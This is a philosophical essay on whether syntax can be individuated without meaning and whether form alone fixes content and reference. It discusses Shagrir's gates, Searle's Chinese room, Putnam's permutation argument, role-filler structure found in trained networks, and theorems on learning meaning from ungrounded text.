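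Stich also has to say what behavior the states explain. People greet a friend by waving, saying "hi", punching him playfully on the arm or pretending to ignore him. These movements have little in common physically. Crane thinks they count as the same behavior because the states that cause them share some of their contents. If so, Stich has relied on content after all.

This objection is weaker for a language model. An engineer can specify everything the model does as probabilities for the next token, without saying what any token means. The engineer needs to refer to content only to explain behavior described in terms such as "answers the question correctly".

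The other option is to ignore everyday psychology and work out the rules from inputs, outputs and internal causes alone. Crane replies with a parody about a railway network. A "well-formed train" consists of an engine and at least one carriage, in any order. The timetable gives the rules, and a train is the 16.05 from Cambridge to Liverpool Street because of its place in the system. Someone could infer all of this by watching the stations, but it would be absurd to conclude that the trains have syntax. Many systems have a causal structure that we can describe without physics, and Crane thinks that without semantics nothing distinguishes syntax from these other structures.

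The parody shows that causal structure isn't enough for syntax, but it is less clear that meaning is what's missing. Rearranging the carriages makes no difference to where the 16.05 stops, whereas a program that applies modus ponens treats "if X then Y" differently from "if Y then X". So one possible test for syntax that doesn't rely on meaning is whether a system has parts that recur in different combinations and processes that respond to how those parts are arranged. A railway whose points switched according to the order of the carriages would pass this test, but calling it syntactic would also be less absurd.

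Crane anticipates that someone might replace syntax with a "syntax-like" notion of this sort. He replies that this notion faces the same dilemma, since it either relies on content to sort what it explains or reduces to causal structure in general. He also says that we understand invented systems of shapes and rules as having syntax only by analogy with real languages. That may be how people came to understand them, but an account of content doesn't require that people discover syntax independently of meaning.

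### Symbols that have their meaning essentially

In *From Ockham to Turing*, Rescorla explores a more radical view, on which meaning is part of what makes some mental symbols the symbols they are. Suppose Nadia has a mental word PARIS. A formal theorist identifies the word by something like its shape and then adds that it refers to Paris, so the same word could have referred to Lyon. On Rescorla's alternative, a mental word that referred to Lyon would be a different word, even if it had the same neural shape. He calls such symbols "semantically permeated" and denies that removing their meaning would leave formal symbols that explain anything.

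The mathematics of computation doesn't show that syntax can be identified without meaning. A Turing machine's instructions don't mention meaning, but they specify only what the machine should do when it finds a certain symbol, not what makes something that symbol. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that vision scientists describe the visual system as computing an object's size partly from an estimate of its depth. They identify these estimates by the sizes and depths they represent, without first identifying them by form.

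One objection is that if reference alone made a symbol what it is, Nadia's two names for Paris would be one symbol, and it would be hard to explain why she accepts a sentence with one and rejects a sentence with the other. Rescorla answers that we can individuate symbols by how they present their object as well as by the object itself. Another objection, from Fodor, is that psychologists also need a local description of the mechanism, one that ignores its history and surroundings. But neuroscience may already provide that description, in which case we might not need a separate formal level between neurons and content.

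Rescorla limits his claim to Turing-style computation and sets neural networks aside. He also allows that a formal description may better fit some invertebrates' navigation, which relies on keeping track of their own movements. So although he shows that the theory of computation gives no reason to assume that syntax is independent of meaning, he does not show that all syntax depends on it.

Gualtiero Piccinini thinks that a system can compute without representing anything, whereas Fodor held that there is "no computation without representation." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Piccinini views a computing system as a mechanism whose parts have functions and together process vehicles according to rules. The rules have to be general enough to apply to vehicles made of different materials, but the vehicles need not mean anything. A program that derives "dax" from "blick"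 and "if blick then dax" seems to be a clear example of computation without representation.

Shagrir notes in *The Nature of Physical Computation* that, on Piccinini's view, the functions that make a laptop a computer depend on its designers' or users' goals. Goals are intentional, so a naturalistic account that relies on them must explain them too. Computation in a machine that people built might therefore be independent of what the machine's states mean but still depend on what people want.

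### One gate, two functions

Shagrir's main argument against such views concerns an electronic gate with two inputs and one output. Each of the three carries a low (0–3 volts), middle (4–6) or high (7–10) voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

To treat the gate as a piece of digital logic, we have to sort three voltages into two digits. We can count only the high voltage as 1, or we can count both middle and high as 1. The order of the inputs makes no difference, so six cases cover everything:

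| Inputs | Output | Only high is 1 | Middle and high are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, middle | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, low | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

On the first grouping, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. On the second, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the gate computes OR. Both groupings put neighboring voltages together and are consistent with how the gate works.

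If the same gate computes AND in one machine and OR in another, something other than its physical behavior must determine how its voltages are grouped. Shagrir concludes that content does. He agrees with Fodor that the process is not sensitive to meaning, but he thinks content can still determine which voltages count as the same computational state. He accepts that many changes of content would not change the computation. For instance, if 0 and 1 stood for an apple and an orange, a calculator would still be in the same computational states. For his argument, it is enough that some changes of content would regroup the voltages.

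A mechanist can reply that the rest of the machine determines the grouping. If the output is connected to a lamp that lights only at 7 volts or more, low and middle outputs have the same effect, which favors AND. A lamp that lights at 4 volts or more favors OR. We can describe both lamps without mentioning representation. Piccinini gives an answer of this kind, based on how a component is connected to nearby inputs and outputs.

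Shagrir objects in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that the same ambiguity can arise for the whole system. For example, a lamp with three levels of brightness would leave both readings open. Some mechanists therefore look to the system's environment. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf do this in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* (2025). They also distinguish the problem of grouping physical states into types, as with the three voltages, from the problem of interpreting those types.

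Shagrir illustrates the second problem with a simpler gate, whose output is high when either input is high and low when both are low. The gate computes OR if high counts as 1, and AND if low counts as 1. In one robot, pressure on a sensor produces a high voltage, and the arm moves when either of two sensors is pressed. In another robot, pressure produces a low voltage, and the arm moves only when both sensors are pressed. We would naturally explain the first arm's movement by OR and the second's by AND. Shagrir thinks the explanations differ because the voltages represent different things in the two robots.

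Frances Egan, whose book Shagrir was discussing, stresses in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the gate has the same causal organization in both robots. She holds that the difference in interpretation follows from the difference in behavior. *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* reports that Piccinini doesn't consider relabeling a threat to the mechanistic view.

Dismissing the labels altogether creates a problem, because swapping every 0 and 1 in the table for AND produces the table for OR. If a digit were only its place in a structure, 0 and 1 would seem to be interchangeable. Doherty, in *Computational Individuation*, argues that a purely structural theory has the absurd consequence that there is only one binary digit. Even Miłkowski, who defends a mechanistic view, grants in *The False Dichotomy Between Causal Realization and Semantic Computation* that an objection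 of this kind is at first sight much harder to handle than others.

The gates show that a component's internal behavior may not determine its computational description. The wiring or the environment might determine it instead, and we can describe both without semantic terms, so the gates don't establish that content is needed. But an account that relies on facts about wiring or environment is no longer purely formal or syntactic.

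### Whether syntax is relative to an observer

John Searle made a much broader claim than Shagrir. He argued in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movements in it has the same structure as the program. He conceded that a stricter definition of computation could exclude walls by requiring the right causal relations among states and suitable behavior if the input had been different. Shagrir's gate is a more serious problem because it meets such requirements.

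Searle thought that a deeper problem would remain. Physics describes particles and forces but not 0s and 1s, so he concluded that syntax exists only relative to someone who interprets the machine. If so, a syntactic explanation of a mind would always need another mind to do the interpreting. Schweizer, in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, also thinks that whether a physical system implements a computation depends on an observer ascribing it to the system.

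White, in *Observer Relativity, Physical Properties and Computation*, replies that Searle has confused depending on a description with depending on an observer. We can describe a wall as the thing whose particles carry out program P, or as the thing whose particles carry out program Q. Both descriptions refer to the same wall, but each implies only that the wall runs the program it mentions. Philosophers call a context "intensional" (not "intentional") when swapping two descriptions of one thing can make this sort of difference. Aristotle noticed the same pattern in doctors who build houses. They build as builders and not as doctors, whether or not anyone observes them.

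White finds the same pattern elsewhere in science. Physicists choose to describe a gas by its pressure, temperature and volume, a choice that groups enormous numbers of microscopic states together. But an ice cube melts whether or not anybody knows about it. Likewise, the clusters an algorithm finds in data depend on which features someone chose to measure. A cell processes DNA in units of three bases, and White regards this as parsing that happens in nature.

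This is a good reply to Searle's inference. People choose the vocabulary of temperature, but the predictions of the resulting laws don't depend on anyone's opinion. A far-fetched mapping from molecules to WordStar predicts nothing about the wall. The DNA example is less useful for showing that syntax can exist without meaning, because White thinks DNA also has a semantics, which is the protein synthesis it directs. None of his examples shows how to choose between two equally predictive groupings, such as those for Shagrir's gate considered by itself.

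### Roles and fillers in trained networks

If a neural network has internal symbols, nobody designed them, so researchers have to look for them. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether networks' vectors have a structure that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. This structure consists of "fillers", such as words, and "roles", such as being first or being the subject of a verb.

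Adding up vectors for words cannot record their order. Suppose the vector for "Paris" is (2, 1) and the vector for "Lyon" is (0, 3). Their sum is (2, 4) whichever city comes first. Smolensky's method also gives each role a vector, say (1, 0) for first place and (0, 1) for second. It then multiplies every number in a filler by every number in its role, which produces a small grid, and adds the grids together:

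| Order | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Paris first, Lyon second | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Lyon first, Paris second | 0, 2 | 3, 1 |

The two orders now have different codes, and each column contains the word that fills one role. McCoy and colleagues allow the network to stretch, rotate and shift this code, so their full formula for a vector E is

E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ and rᵢ are the vectors for each filler and its role, ⊗ is the multiplication just described, W does the stretching and rotating, and b does the shifting.

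In one experiment they trained ten small networks to reverse lists of letters. Each network had an encoder, which turned a list into one vector, and a decoder, which produced the reversed list from that vector. They then fitted the formula to the encoder's vectors, substituted the formula's vectors for them and checked whether the decoder still gave the right answer. When a letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, the decoder was right at least 99.98% of the time in every network. It did poorly when every letter had the same role. It also did worse when a letter's role was defined by its neighbors, even though that scheme has 729 roles and the successful one has 21, so extra flexibility doesn't explain the success.

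McCoy and colleagues ran a larger version of the test on GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, with six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and language. They replaced the model's vectors for the variable part of the input at every layer, and its accuracy on each task stayed within 2.36% of the original. They also edited single roles. For the input "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the code for "polite" describing the tourists and added the code for "polite" describing the economists. The model usually responded as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". The average success rate across 31 types of edit was 0.903.

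To check that the formula hadn't learned a separate code for each pair of filler and role, they left out some pairs, such as the letter C in third place, when fitting it. It still predicted the missing pairs much better than a strong baseline did for almost all the networks, though not for GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) reports similar results. In small networks that copied or reversed sequences, substituted vectors gave the correct output 99.97% of the time on average. For simple sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", the formula accounted for over 90% of the variation in the vectors of models built to encode text, and over 60% in those of general language models.

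These findings bear on Crane's parody of train science. The reversing networks have parts that recur in different positions, and the output depends on how the parts are arranged. We can specify the letters, their positions and the correct output without saying what any letter means, and in these lists the letters mean nothing. So the networks appear to have something like syntax without semantics, unless we insist that the word "syntax" applies only to languages.

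McCoy and colleagues call their method supervised because a person must propose a role scheme before the fitting starts. For GPT-OSS, they wrote rules that assigned roles such as "adjective modifying the direct object" or a letter's position in a list stored in a variable. Zhang and McCoy also specified roles by hand. An earlier version of the method let a program form its own roles for a recurrent network, so a human hypothesis isn't always necessary. Supplying a role is also not the same as supplying a meaning, since roles like "first" and "last" are not semantic, though people had to understand the sentences and the code to think of some of the other roles.

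A more serious limitation is that a successful fit doesn't identify a unique set of roles. If a network recorded positions only from left to right, a scheme that counted from both ends would also fit it perfectly, because that scheme includes the left-to-right positions. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this, and their aim was to show that some scheme of this type fits. This is a milder version of the problem with Shagrir's gate. Further experiments might rule out unnecessary roles, but the current results don't show that each network has exactly one correct syntactic description.

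The structure is also only approximate. In another test, a separate decoder tried to reconstruct complex sentences from the vector that GPT-OSS computes for the final period. It got 71% exactly right from the model's own vectors and 96% from the cleaner versions produced by the formula. McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks are almost, but not quite, symbol systems. If so, we need a way to decide how much a vector can vary and still count as the same symbol. We can reasonably judge this by the vector's effect on later computation, without knowing what the symbol means.

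### What follows if syntax depends on content

Explaining why an activation is about Paris by citing its syntactic role is circular if it has that role only because of what it and the other activations are about. Piccinini raised this problem for people who define computation semantically and then use computation to explain content. Shagrir accepts the point, but he thinks they can avoid the circularity if they also explain the content in some other, nonsemantic way. They cannot assume that an explanation is naturalistic just because it is computational. Syntax could then help explain how a system reasons, but it could not give the system's states their content.

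Explaining content by syntax is circular only if states have their syntax because of their content. The slogan "no syntax without semantics" is too weak to establish this. Everything with a shape also has a size, but things don't have their shapes because of their sizes. Crane's claim that semantics picks out syntax suggests that syntax does depend on content in this way, and Rescorla's view implies it for the symbols he has in mind.

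Even if the stronger view is right, a naturalist could still appeal to causal structure. The numbers in a language model and their effects on one another are the same whether or not we call any of them syntactic. The reversing networks suggest that such effects can include much language-like structure. If Crane is right, we would have to call this structure causal rather than syntactic, but we could still ask whether it determines content. If Shagrir is right that internal facts sometimes don't settle how to group a system's states, the base would also have to include facts about how the system is connected to its surroundings.

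## Whether form alone fixes content and reference

Even if we can identify a system's syntax without knowing what any of its symbols mean, the syntax might determine those meanings, as molecular motion determines the temperature of a gas. The best-known argument against this is John Searle's Chinese room. Some arguments from logic are more precise, because they show exactly how to change what symbols refer to without changing the symbols.

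### The Chinese room

Searle (1990), in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, imagines sitting in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols, which look to him like squiggles. He has a rule book in English for matching symbols with other symbols by shape. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand the questions or the answers.

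He uses the story to support the third premise of this argument:

1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents.
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantics nor sufficient for it.

Searle concludes that programs are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them. He is attacking the view that anything running the right program, whatever it is made of, must have a mind. He accepts that machines can think, since he counts people as biological machines.

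Many critics reply that the man in Searle's Chinese room is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This answer isn't conclusive, because a process in someone's head might understand things that the person doesn't. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, agrees with the critics that the man's failure to understand doesn't show that the system fails to understand. He thinks we still need to explain how the system could understand when the part that manipulates the symbols does not.

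Searle extends the argument to neural networks by replacing the room with a gym where people who speak only English each do the work of one or more parts of the network. Any parallel computation can also run one step at a time, so he thinks the gym adds nothing relevant. If he is right, the argument covers language models too. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, replies that networks now do things Searle considered specifically biological, such as recognizing faces without elaborate geometrical calculation. That counts against some of Searle's views about brains, but not against premise 3, because Searle already assumes that the room performs perfectly.

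A more serious problem is that the Chinese room story conflates understanding with content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle said in 2010 that he had shown that a program is insufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". The man's ignorance of Chinese is decent evidence about what he consciously understands, but weaker evidence about whether any state of the system is about anything, since states might have content without anyone being aware of it.

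Searle also has an argument that concerns content directly. He imagines interpreting the symbols he shuffles as chess moves, while an onlooker interprets them as stock market predictions. He asks which of these meanings the symbols would have if they got their meaning from the way he manipulates them.

### Changing the meanings and keeping the symbols

Searle doesn't show that a long conversation in Chinese could really be read as a game of chess. Schweizer, in *Cognitive Computation sans Representation*, gives a smaller example that anyone can check. A machine reads two digits and prints a third. People normally take 0 to denote falsehood and 1 to denote truth, but they could do the opposite:

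| Digits | 0 is false, 1 is true | 0 is true, 1 is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 → 0 | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| 0, 1 → 1 | false, true → true | true, false → false |
| 1, 0 → 1 | true, false → true | false, true → false |
| 1, 1 → 1 | true, true → true | false, false → false |

The machine computes OR on the first reading and AND on the second. With Shagrir's gates, the question was which voltages count as which digits. Here the digits are settled and only their meanings change. Making the machine bigger doesn't by itself settle which reading is right. In a circuit built from AND, OR and NOT, swapping the digits' meanings turns every AND into OR and every OR into AND, leaves NOT unchanged, and still gives a consistent reading of the whole circuit.

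Schweizer concludes that content is an interpretation people give to a computation, and that cognitive science can do without it. The example supports only the weaker claim that the machine's operations on digits don't settle what the digits denote, though something else about the machine or its use might.

The permutation argument, which Hilary Putnam made famous in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), does for a whole language what Schweizer does for two digits. An interpretation I gives each name an object and each predicate the objects, or ordered lists of objects, that it is true of. Let p be any one-to-one mapping of the domain (the objects under discussion) onto itself. Then define a new interpretation J:

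J(a) = p(I(a)) for each name a

J(F) = {(p(d₁), …, p(dₙ)) : (d₁, …, dₙ) ∈ I(F)} for each predicate F

Each name now refers to the p-image of its old referent, and each predicate applies to the p-images of its old instances. Suppose the domain is Paris, Lyon and Marseille, and p sends Paris to Lyon, Lyon to Marseille and Marseille to Paris:

| Expression | Old interpretation | New interpretation |
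|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | Paris | Lyon |
| "Lyon" | Lyon | Marseille |
| "Marseille" | Marseille | Paris |
| "is on the coast" | Marseille | Paris |
| "is north of" | (Paris, Lyon), (Paris, Marseille), (Lyon, Marseille) | (Lyon, Marseille), (Lyon, Paris), (Marseille, Paris) |

"Paris is north of Lyon" was true because the pair (Paris, Lyon) was on the list for "is north of". It is still true, because "Paris" now refers to Lyon, "Lyon" now refers to Marseille, and (Lyon, Marseille) is on the new list. "Lyon is north of Paris" was false and still is, because (Marseille, Lyon) is not on the new list.

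The same holds for every sentence. Because p is one-to-one, a list of objects is in the old extension of a predicate exactly when its image is in the new one, so simple sentences keep their truth values. Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" also keep their truth values, which depend only on those of their parts. So do sentences with "every" and "some", because p covers the whole domain, and each object that could make a general claim true or false therefore has a counterpart. If the construction is repeated for every possible world, the two readings give each sentence the same truth value in every world.

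One could fairly object that J is only a mathematical function, not a meaning the words could really have had, since the argument doesn't show that J is correct or even that it could have been. But the argument does show that we cannot defend the ordinary interpretation merely by pointing out that it makes the right sentences true. Nor can we appeal to how the symbols cause one another, since that is also the same under J.

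### What structure can settle

The symbols in a system may refer to whatever things are arranged in the same way as the symbols, but Max Newman raised a problem for a view of this kind in 1928. Bertrand Russell had suggested that we know the world beyond our perceptions only by its structure. Newman pointed out that the existence of a structure in a collection of things hardly constrains the collection. For example, consider the claim that some relation puts three things in a line. If any list of pairs counts as a relation, the pairs (spoon, Moon), (spoon, seven) and (Moon, seven) form a relation that puts a spoon, the Moon and the number seven in a line. The claim is true of any three things, so we learn from it only how many there are.

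An obvious reply is to specify the relations. Being north of something, for example, doesn't hold between the Moon and the number seven. Once the relations are fixed, structure can narrow down reference much further, and how far depends on how symmetrical the structure is.

An automorphism of a structure is a one-to-one mapping of its objects onto themselves that preserves every relation, so that for a relation R,

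R(x, y) if and only if R(p(x), p(y)).

An automorphism rearranges the objects in a structure while preserving every relation among them. Leaving every object in place always qualifies, and this is called the trivial automorphism. If distance is the only relation, three towns at equal distances from one another have six automorphisms, because every rearrangement preserves the distances. Distance therefore can't distinguish one town from another. A structure has only the trivial automorphism when every other rearrangement changes some relation. If the structure is finite, this happens exactly when each object has a description, in terms of the structure's relations, that fits it alone. The relation *north of* provides such descriptions for Paris, Lyon and Marseille. Paris is north of both others, Lyon is north of Marseille only, and Marseille is north of neither.

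If "is north of" already has its ordinary meaning, the truths about which city is north of which leave only one way to assign the three names. But the permutation argument reassigns predicates along with names, so its mapping doesn't need to be an automorphism of *north of*. The lack of symmetry helps fix what the names refer to only after something else has settled which relations the predicates stand for.

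David Lewis proposed in the 1980s that some properties and relations are more natural than others, and that a correct interpretation favors them. The new list for "is north of" looks gerrymandered, since it pairs Lyon with both Marseille, to its south, and Paris, to its north. Putnam answered such proposals by calling them "just more theory". If we add the sentence "our words stand for natural relations", he would reinterpret "natural" too. Lewis replied that the relations themselves have to be natural, whether or not anyone describes them that way.

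Lewis's reply seems right, and it rules out most permutations, but not all of them in a small language. If p swaps Paris and Marseille and leaves Lyon alone, the new list for "is north of" is (Marseille, Lyon), (Marseille, Paris) and (Lyon, Paris). This is the relation *south of*, which is as natural as the original. Adding "is on the coast" would favor the original interpretation, because the new one would have to make that predicate true of Paris. A language as rich as English may have no rival interpretation that is natural throughout, but nobody has proved this.

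Naturalness could also favor the wrong meanings. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that many ordinary words might need "grue-like" definitions in terms of whatever is fundamental to reality. ("Grue" is Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green if observed before a certain date and blue otherwise.) Words such as "unicorn" and "Sherlock Holmes" refer to nothing, yet they are part of the structure that different systems of word vectors share. A theory that relies on naturalness therefore needs a notion of naturalness that covers cities and coffee cups as well as electrons. Even if such a theory succeeds, it explains reference partly by what the world is like, rather than by form alone.

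### Renumbering the tokens

We can change a language model's symbols without changing its structure, because the index for each token is arbitrary. Let π be any permutation of the indices. Before training, we replace each token number t with π(t) throughout the text. We then move the initial embedding for t, and the weights that produce its score as a possible next token, to position π(t).

The model looks up the same list of numbers for "Paris" as before, so every layer computes the same activations. It gives the same probability to the token that actually comes next, and so has the same loss. If the training algorithm treats all positions in the vocabulary alike, and meets the texts in the same order with the same random choices, it makes the same adjustments, except that some of them now apply to rows in different places. The two models therefore match after one step, and by the same reasoning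 after every step. Apart from rounding, they end up related by

P′(π(t) | π(c)) = P(t | c),

where c is the preceding text and π(c) is the same text renumbered. All the other weights are identical.

This shows that the indices contribute nothing to what the model learns about Paris. Whatever it learns comes from the patterns in which tokens occur, together with its design and starting values. But renumbering doesn't show that "Paris" could have referred to Lyon, because the renumbered token still replaces the word "Paris" in text that people wrote about Paris, and a program still turns it back into "Paris" for Nadia to read. Like printing a book in a new typeface, renumbering changes the vehicle and gives us no reason to think the content has changed. It therefore differs from the permutation argument, which keeps the vehicles and changes what they refer to.

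A better test of reference is to imagine a distant planet whose inhabitants happen to have written exactly the same text as ours, but about their own cities. Training on their text in the same way would produce a model identical to ours. If that model's states would be about their cities while our model's states are about French cities, form doesn't settle reference. This conclusion assumes that reference depends on where the text came from, which is a matter of causes and history.

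A trained model may have very little symmetry. A symmetry, or automorphism, of its probabilities would be a reshuffling π of its words such that P(π(t) | π(c)) = P(t | c) for every word t and context c. Swapping "Paris" and "Lyon" would almost certainly fail this test, because the two words have different probabilities after "The Eiffel Tower is in". Each common word probably has a unique place in the model's structure, which is also why researchers can try to match the word vectors of two languages without a dictionary. But a unique place does not by itself make "Paris" refer to a city.

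### Meaning as role

Some philosophers and scientists think this discussion gives reference too much importance. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning. In their story, an octopus learns to use words correctly by listening in on two people who communicate through an undersea cable, but nothing it has learned about the word "coconut" would help it identify one. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, they took meaning to be a relation between expressions and something outside language, namely the communicative intentions those expressions convey.

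In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reply that Bender and Koller assume reference is important without demonstrating it. People understand "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" although there is nothing to point to. They can also easily imagine postage stamps made of glass or stamps that ants read by smell, so no list of actual stamps gives "postage stamp" its meaning. Its meaning depends on how the concept is related to paying, letters and delivery. On this theory, called conceptual role semantics, a state's content depends largely on its relations to other states. Reference is an optional part of a concept's role, important for some concepts but not for others.

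Text could reveal such roles because people's concepts helped produce it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the Moon. They also cite AlphaFold, a network trained to predict the shapes of single proteins. Its predicted structures often leave the right space for a zinc ion, although it never received data about zinc ions. So we can't tell what a network could infer from its training data just by looking at the data.

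This is a good reply to the claim that text-only models have no meaning of any kind. It is less convincing about reference. Piantadosi and Hill say that having the right relations lets someone determine what a concept refers to. But if we explain the reference of "stamp" by "letter" and "delivery", we still have to explain the reference of those words. *Deictic Codes, Demonstratives, and Reference* (2025) reports Devitt's version of this objection, that some words must refer without depending on the reference of others. One study that Piantadosi and Hill cite suggests that a few examples connecting words to the world might be enough for language models to align their existing structure with the real one. The structure alone does not supply those examples.

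William Rapaport answers Searle most directly, by claiming that syntax suffices for semantics. *Semiotic Systems, Computers, and the Mind* starts from the idea that a thinker has direct access only to internal representatives of things. When Nadia looks at a pink ice cube, light causes one pattern of neural activity, and her thought "that's a pink ice cube" is another. Semantics is usually a relation between two sets of things, such as words and objects. If the word and the representative of the object are both in her head, they are related within one system, and Rapaport counts all relations within a system as syntax. A computer with a camera could relate its symbols to its images in the same way.

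He also answers the worry about endless interpretation. We usually understand one thing in terms of another that we already understand. To avoid a regress, we must understand something directly, and he thinks we do this by getting used to how its parts relate to one another.

Rapaport may well be right that this is how understanding works from the inside. But his argument doesn't show that form fixes reference, because it doesn't explain why one internal pattern represents the ice cube and not something else. He mentions the causal links between the ice cube and the pattern, and he restricts his case to computers with an interface to the world. He also uses "syntax" very broadly. In his essay "Semantics as Syntax", in the American Philosophical Association's *Philosophy and Computers* (2017), any collection of objects with properties and relations has a syntax, including the world itself.

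The same essay contains an example of what roles can do. Rapaport gives rules for marks that he leaves uninterpreted. They include steps from F2(A, B) to A, from A and B together to F2(A, B), and from F3(A, B) and A to B. A logician will recognize F2 as "and" and F3 as "if … then". Schweizer's trick of exchanging truth and falsehood would turn F2 into "or", but then the step from F2(A, B) to A could lead from a truth to a falsehood. So the rules exclude that reading, provided the steps are supposed to preserve truth. Even then, they allow a few odd interpretations, such as one on which every sentence is true. Requiring the steps to preserve truth also relies on a semantic property, which a naturalistic account would have to replace with, for example, facts about what the system goes on to accept and do.

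Logical words are therefore the best candidates for expressions that get their meaning from form. Inferential content, which covers what follows from a claim and what the claim follows from, is different from reference. A system could treat "Paris is north of Lyon" as implying "Lyon is south of Paris" whatever cities the names pick out. The philosopher Robert Brandom builds his theory of meaning on inference, and *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) applies his distinctions to AI. Brandom's own view, strong inferentialism, includes the situations in which it is right to make a claim and the consequences of making it. Hyper-inferentialism relies only on inferences between claims. The paper finds that text-only models may fit hyper-inferentialism but not strong inferentialism, while models that also process other kinds of input could fit the strong version. Even a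 theory of meaning based on inference may therefore need more than text alone provides.

### What the theorems show

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) try to replace the octopus thought experiment with a mathematical argument. They consider a learner that sees strings but not what the strings denote. The learner can query an "oracle" about whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. The oracle is an idealized version of the tests programmers often write to assert that two expressions have the same value. To succeed, the learner must represent each expression in a way that lets another procedure always determine, from the representations of any two expressions, whether they have the same value in a given context.

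Their first theorem is a positive result for "strongly transparent" languages, in which an expression has the same value wherever it is valid. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one that equals the target, then records that string's position. In a language of sums, the first match for both "2+6" and "4+4" is "8", so they get the same number.

The learner doesn't find out from this that "8" denotes eight. If we replaced every value with its image under a one-to-one mapping, equal expressions would still be equal and the oracle would give the same answers. The theorem is about recovering whether expressions have the same value, and by the permutation argument, such a learner could not work out from that what the values are.

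The second theorem shows that no method works for the whole class of languages. The programs contain a symbol M that stands for a secret number, possibly infinity, and they test whether some number n is less than M. Suppose the learner has asked about values of n up to 100 and found the test true each time. M could be 101 or infinite, and the learner must give the same representations in both cases. But when n is 101, the test is false if M is 101 and true if M is infinite. The same problem arises for some larger n whatever finite set of questions the learner asks.

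This result is narrow because it requires perfect performance in every one of infinitely many contexts and allows the secret number to be anything. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a limit of a million. An agent that could run the programs, but only finitely many times, would also fail to tell 101 from infinity. So the difficulty comes at least partly from generalizing beyond finite evidence, not just from lacking access to referents. The paper proves nothing about natural languages, though Merrill and colleagues expect those to be harder, if anything.

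Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, reach a more optimistic result about entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible situation in which the first is. They begin with an unrealistic speaker who picks at random, with equal chances, from the sentences that are true in the speaker's situation. For texts by such speakers,

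x entails y if and only if p(xy) = p(xx),

where p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y. Suppose a speaker has zero, one or two cats, with equal probability, and can say "I have at least two cats" (x), "I have at least one cat" (y) or nothing more. Someone with two cats has three equally likely options at each step, and only such a person can say x. So p(xx) and p(xy) are both 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27, and x entails y. In the other direction, p(yx) is also 1/27, but people with one cat can repeat y as well, so p(yy) is 13/108. The two are not equal, and y doesn't entail x.

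Their main theorem uses better speakers, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, who balance the information they give against the effort of speaking. The equation becomes

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$),

where $ marks the end of a text. Roughly, adding y after x is then as pointless as saying y twice. The proof assumes that listeners absorb everything the first time, so that repetition is useless to them. It also assumes exact probabilities. Estimating these by counting would take about 10¹⁰ sentences for sentences of four words, roughly the training data of GPT-3, and about 10¹⁷ for sentences of ten words. A language model could estimate them without counting, but training gives it little reason to be accurate about texts as rare as the same sentence twice.

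Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to the largest Llama-2. It distinguished entailment from non-entailment better than chance on all the broad collections of sentence pairs, and it tended to work better with models that predicted text better. But the direction was the opposite of what the theory predicted. People were expected to avoid saying what they had already implied, yet entailed sentences were more likely than others. People repeat themselves, for instance when they explain something. In samples of books, news and reviews, between about 0.2% and 1.9% of sentences were entailed by the five before them, compared with a rough prediction of at most 0.001%.

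The result was backwards, and the researchers learned which way to read the scores by checking them against pairs that people had already labeled. The experiment is still evidence that the probabilities contain information about entailment, as the theory broadly predicts, but it is not a method for discovering entailment from form without prior knowledge of meaning.

Entailment is also only a relation among sentences. The equations in Merrill and colleagues' 2022 paper add up probabilities over possible situations without identifying any of them. If we swapped the situations that sentences describe, and moved their probabilities with them, every text would be as likely as before and every entailment would remain. Merrill and colleagues also prove that an ideal model's probabilities encode any semantic relation, as long as each rival account of what sentences mean would make some text more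 or less likely. But the permutation argument provides rival accounts that need not change the likelihood of any text.

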